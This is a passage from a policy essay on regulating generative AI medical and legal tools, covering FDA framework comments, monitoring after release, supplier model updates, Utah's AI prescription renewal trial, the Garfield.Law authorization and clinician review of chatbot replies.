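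Business groups want clearer rules and fewer automatic consequences. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but argues that they give companies and reviewers no consistent way to place a device, so it asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also warns that if a small difference in position brings a much heavier burden, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the danger.

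The Chamber opposes treating functions as riskier merely because patients use them. It would consider how the output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first and how urgent the matter is. That test is fair, and the crisis chatbot does badly on it because nobody reviews its reply before the user acts on it.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring after release. Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after any important change, and watch for drift, meaning a decline in performance as the users, data or model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations.

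Innolitics strongly favors the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version with one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies and has campaigned for this policy since 2024, but it is right that some failures appear only in use, as OpenAI found with long ChatGPT conversations.

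The exchange is much less attractive for rare and deadly failures. The safety case's rule was to suspend the chatbot after four or more misses in a monthly sample of 100 crisis conversations. Suppose a larger service has 1,000 crises a month and the true failure rate is 3%, three times what the panel accepted. The rule would then have about a 35% chance of triggering in any month. On average it would take nearly three months to trigger, and the chatbot would miss about 85 people in crisis in that time. If the cases were realistic, a test of 1,000 simulated conversations before release would have produced about 30 failures without harming anyone.

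Even that assumes the clinicians can find the crisis conversations. At the weekly rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, they would have to check about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 in crisis. A classifier could narrow the search, but they would miss any crises it failed to detect.

A clinic can reasonably accept more uncertainty about failures that are common, easy to notice and reversible. It could release the chatbot without knowing whether users find its follow-up question irritating, and fix the wording a month later if they do. But it should know before release how often the chatbot misses someone who has taken an overdose.

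Lenz doubts that the FDA would readily make the exchange. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it.

People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. After an earlier FDA request for views on how to measure AI devices in use, Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to keep its existing rules. An approval that relies on monitoring should specify who will read the conversations and who will pay them.

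### When the supplier changes the model

Many device companies build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. A hospital would notice a stranger working in place of a licensed doctor, but it might not notice if a supplier replaced the model behind its chatbot, because the chatbot's name, logo and greeting would stay the same.

The FDA is considering responses to a change ranging from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorization beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render notes that companies may struggle to describe changes to a generative model in advance, especially changes that someone else makes.

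After an update, the company would repeat the examination it gave before release and compare the new results with the original ones. This comparison is useful only if the examination includes enough cases. If the old version failed 5 of 1,000 independent cases and the new one fails 15, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time between equally reliable versions. With 200 cases, the same rates would produce one failure and three, and the approver would learn almost nothing from the difference.

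The company also has to know when the model changes. Innolitics proposed running a standard set of tests every night, so a sudden shift in the results would reveal an unannounced update. This is a sensible backup, but a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes is better, because small nightly tests can easily miss a change in rare crisis replies.

A device company may know little about how its supplier trained the model. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", which the developer would send to the FDA in confidence. Hall Render lists what it might contain:

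- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and ways it fails
- results on health care tests, including results for subgroups
- built-in safeguards
- commitments about updates, and whether logs are available for audits

Device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission, without necessarily seeing it. Filing it would not mean the model was approved for any medical use, and each company would still have to show that its own product is safe. The safety officer at a hospital could not read the file either, so it would help her only because an FDA reviewer with the right expertise had read it. Developers may not file one, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

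### How well an exam predicts conduct

A medical exam tests a tiny part of what a doctor will do. It works reasonably well because examiners know what else to expect from people who pass. Nearly all of those who can diagnose a heart attack from a written case can also notice that a patient is gray and sweating, remember what he said five minutes ago, and recognize when a remark is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so examiners don't test these abilities.

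An examiner can't assume these abilities in a model. McCoy, quoted by Medscape (2026), uses "fragile frontier" to describe how a model can do exceedingly well on one test and fail abysmally on another. In one scenario from the tests of ChatGPT Health, lab results that should have made no difference caused its crisis alert to disappear. A medical board wouldn't think to test whether a doctor still recognizes suicidal thoughts after reading a normal blood count.

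The Chamber similarly objects to the FDA's word "competency". It prefers to test whether a device performs named tasks under stated conditions, such as recognizing when someone needs urgent care, because a general claim of competence could suggest that the device has humanlike abilities. This is good advice for an approver. If she is told that a chatbot "passed the same exam as a psychiatrist", she may assume it can do everything else a psychiatrist can. Reporting that it "recognized 970 of these 1,000 messages" avoids suggesting this.

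Doctors also have reasons to behave well when no examiner is watching. Most care about their patients, and a careless doctor can lose her reputation, her income and her license. Suspending a model deters only the company that sells it. Licensing a model therefore gives the public much less protection than licensing a person, unless the company or a named professional has something to lose.

A licensing body's mistakes are more serious with AI systems because one system can serve far more people than one doctor. A bad doctor may harm hundreds of patients before anyone stops her, but her colleagues will make different mistakes. A popular chatbot could repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, with everyone who writes a certain kind of message.

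In some ways, though, a model is easier to test than a person. A tester can run 10,000 cases overnight, repeat the same case 100 times, change one word, and give the whole test again after every update. An exam for a model can therefore be much longer than an exam for a doctor, and it should include questions that would be unreasonable to ask a human.

### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

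On January 6, 2026, Utah announced what it called the country's first state-approved program to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the company Doctronic's system evaluates a patient's answers and renews an existing prescription without a clinician's involvement at the time.

Much of the protection comes from the system's narrow scope. It can't start anyone on a new drug. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* reports that the system can renew medicines other than controlled substances for 30 to 90 days, and that it should pass a case to a clinician when it detects a concern. A patient who wants a renewal has usually taken the drug for a while, and a doctor once judged it suitable, so the system starts from a much safer position than one that makes a diagnosis.

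Utah also adopted a form of supervised practice. Politico reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system handled that class alone. If the physicians found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The review could therefore expose an obviously unsafe system without being able to show that serious errors are rare. The review would be more convincing if the physicians made their own decisions before seeing the system's.

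The company's main evidence, reported by the Deseret News, was that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. According to Politico, that figure came from 500 urgent care cases. Choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from noticing that a patient's blood pressure pill has become dangerous because her kidneys are failing. The figure shows that the system has considerable medical ability, but an expert asked to approve renewals should want a test of renewals that includes many cases where the prescription should not be renewed.

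Much of the remaining assurance came from assigning responsibility for mistakes. Politico reported that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance that covers the system. Utah grants such permissions through "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax certain rules for a limited time. Under the state's law, their terms can include compensation for users, a period for correcting violations, and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The state had earlier made such an agreement with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, so a crisis chatbot could also receive this kind of permission.

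On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), thanking the members for their expertise and defending the agreement. In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that the board wanted the trial stopped. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

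The board members had more authority in medicine than anyone else involved, but like the clinicians who advised OpenAI, they could not veto the release. A separate agency, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, ran the program. A domain expert who joins such a trial should find out beforehand what happens if she objects.

One dispute concerned what patient information is available to the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 *Policy Memorandum* considers whether the trial should depend on access to each patient's existing health record. It lists the advantages of access and compares them with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair to Doctronic, since a busy doctor may also renew a drug without reading the whole record. But a doctor who knows the patient may remember that they fell last month. A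 patient who doesn't know that the fall matters won't mention it to Doctronic, which then can't take it into account, however well it interprets the patient's answers.

The state planned to track medication adherence, speed of access, patient satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost, and to publish the findings, according to TechBuzz News (2026). Every measure except safety could improve while a rare, serious error went unnoticed. The safety results will need to include patients whose prescriptions the system should have refused to renew, and finding those patients means checking what happened to people after they received their pills.

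### Garfield.Law and its accountable solicitors

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized an AI-driven law firm called Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system can draft a letter demanding payment and prepare the documents for a claim.

The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk that the AI would invent things. Garfield.Law's system may not propose case law, because language models were well known for citing court decisions that don't exist. The system must also get the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the SRA said it would monitor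 the firm closely.

A lawyer can judge all of these conditions without knowing how the model works. The ban on proposing case law is especially sensible because it removes a dangerous task instead of requiring the firm to prove that the model does it safely. But the SRA's announcement included no error rate. The SRA had authorized a firm with solicitors it could discipline, without certifying that a model drafts claims correctly.

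This is reasonable for small debts. A mistake might cost a client a few thousand pounds, the client can read the letter before it goes out, and a court examines the claim if the debtor disputes it. The client knows whether the customer paid the invoice, so she can catch some of the most important errors before approving the letter. She is much less likely to notice legal mistakes, so the solicitors have to catch those.

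Utah and the SRA both made uncertain behavior acceptable by limiting the task and holding someone responsible for it. Both methods work much less well for the crisis chatbot. Its maker can limit it to appointments and sleep advice, but people will still tell it that they want to die. Asking a person in crisis to approve each step would be absurd. Insurance can compensate a family after a death, and the threat of a claim gives the company a reason to be careful, but the approver still wouldn't know how often the chatbot fails. She needs much stronger evidence of how it behaves than either regulator published.

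### Relying on a clinician to check each output

When evidence of behavior is weak, a company can promise that a professional will check the outputs. Many professionals object. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how the devices perform, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, supports part of their case.

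A better model can also make its human checker less careful. Suppose a counselor approves a crisis chatbot's replies before users see them. At first, one reply in ten is bad. She sees a bad one every few minutes, stays alert and catches 90% of them, so 1% of all replies are bad and reach a user. The company then improves the model until only one reply in 50 is bad. After hours of good replies, she begins to skim and catches only half of the bad ones. Bad replies that reach users still make up 1% of the total, although the model makes one-fifth as many mistakes. These figures are invented, but a hospital can measure its own counselor's catch rate by mixing replies with known faults into the queue and counting how many she stops.

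The other difficulty is that the counselor has to read the conversation, which may be an hour long, to judge a reply to a veiled message. The person in crisis has to wait while she reads, and by the end she could have written the reply herself. If she reads only the reply, she can catch a lethal dose or a missing helpline number, but she won't know if, say, the user said goodbye to his dog 40 messages earlier.

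The FDA has asked whether it should sometimes evaluate the person and the AI as a team. It should do so for any service that counts a clinician's check as a safeguard. The test would use the staff who will do the job, working at the speed the job requires and near the end of a night shift, and it would count the bad replies that get past both the model and the clinician.
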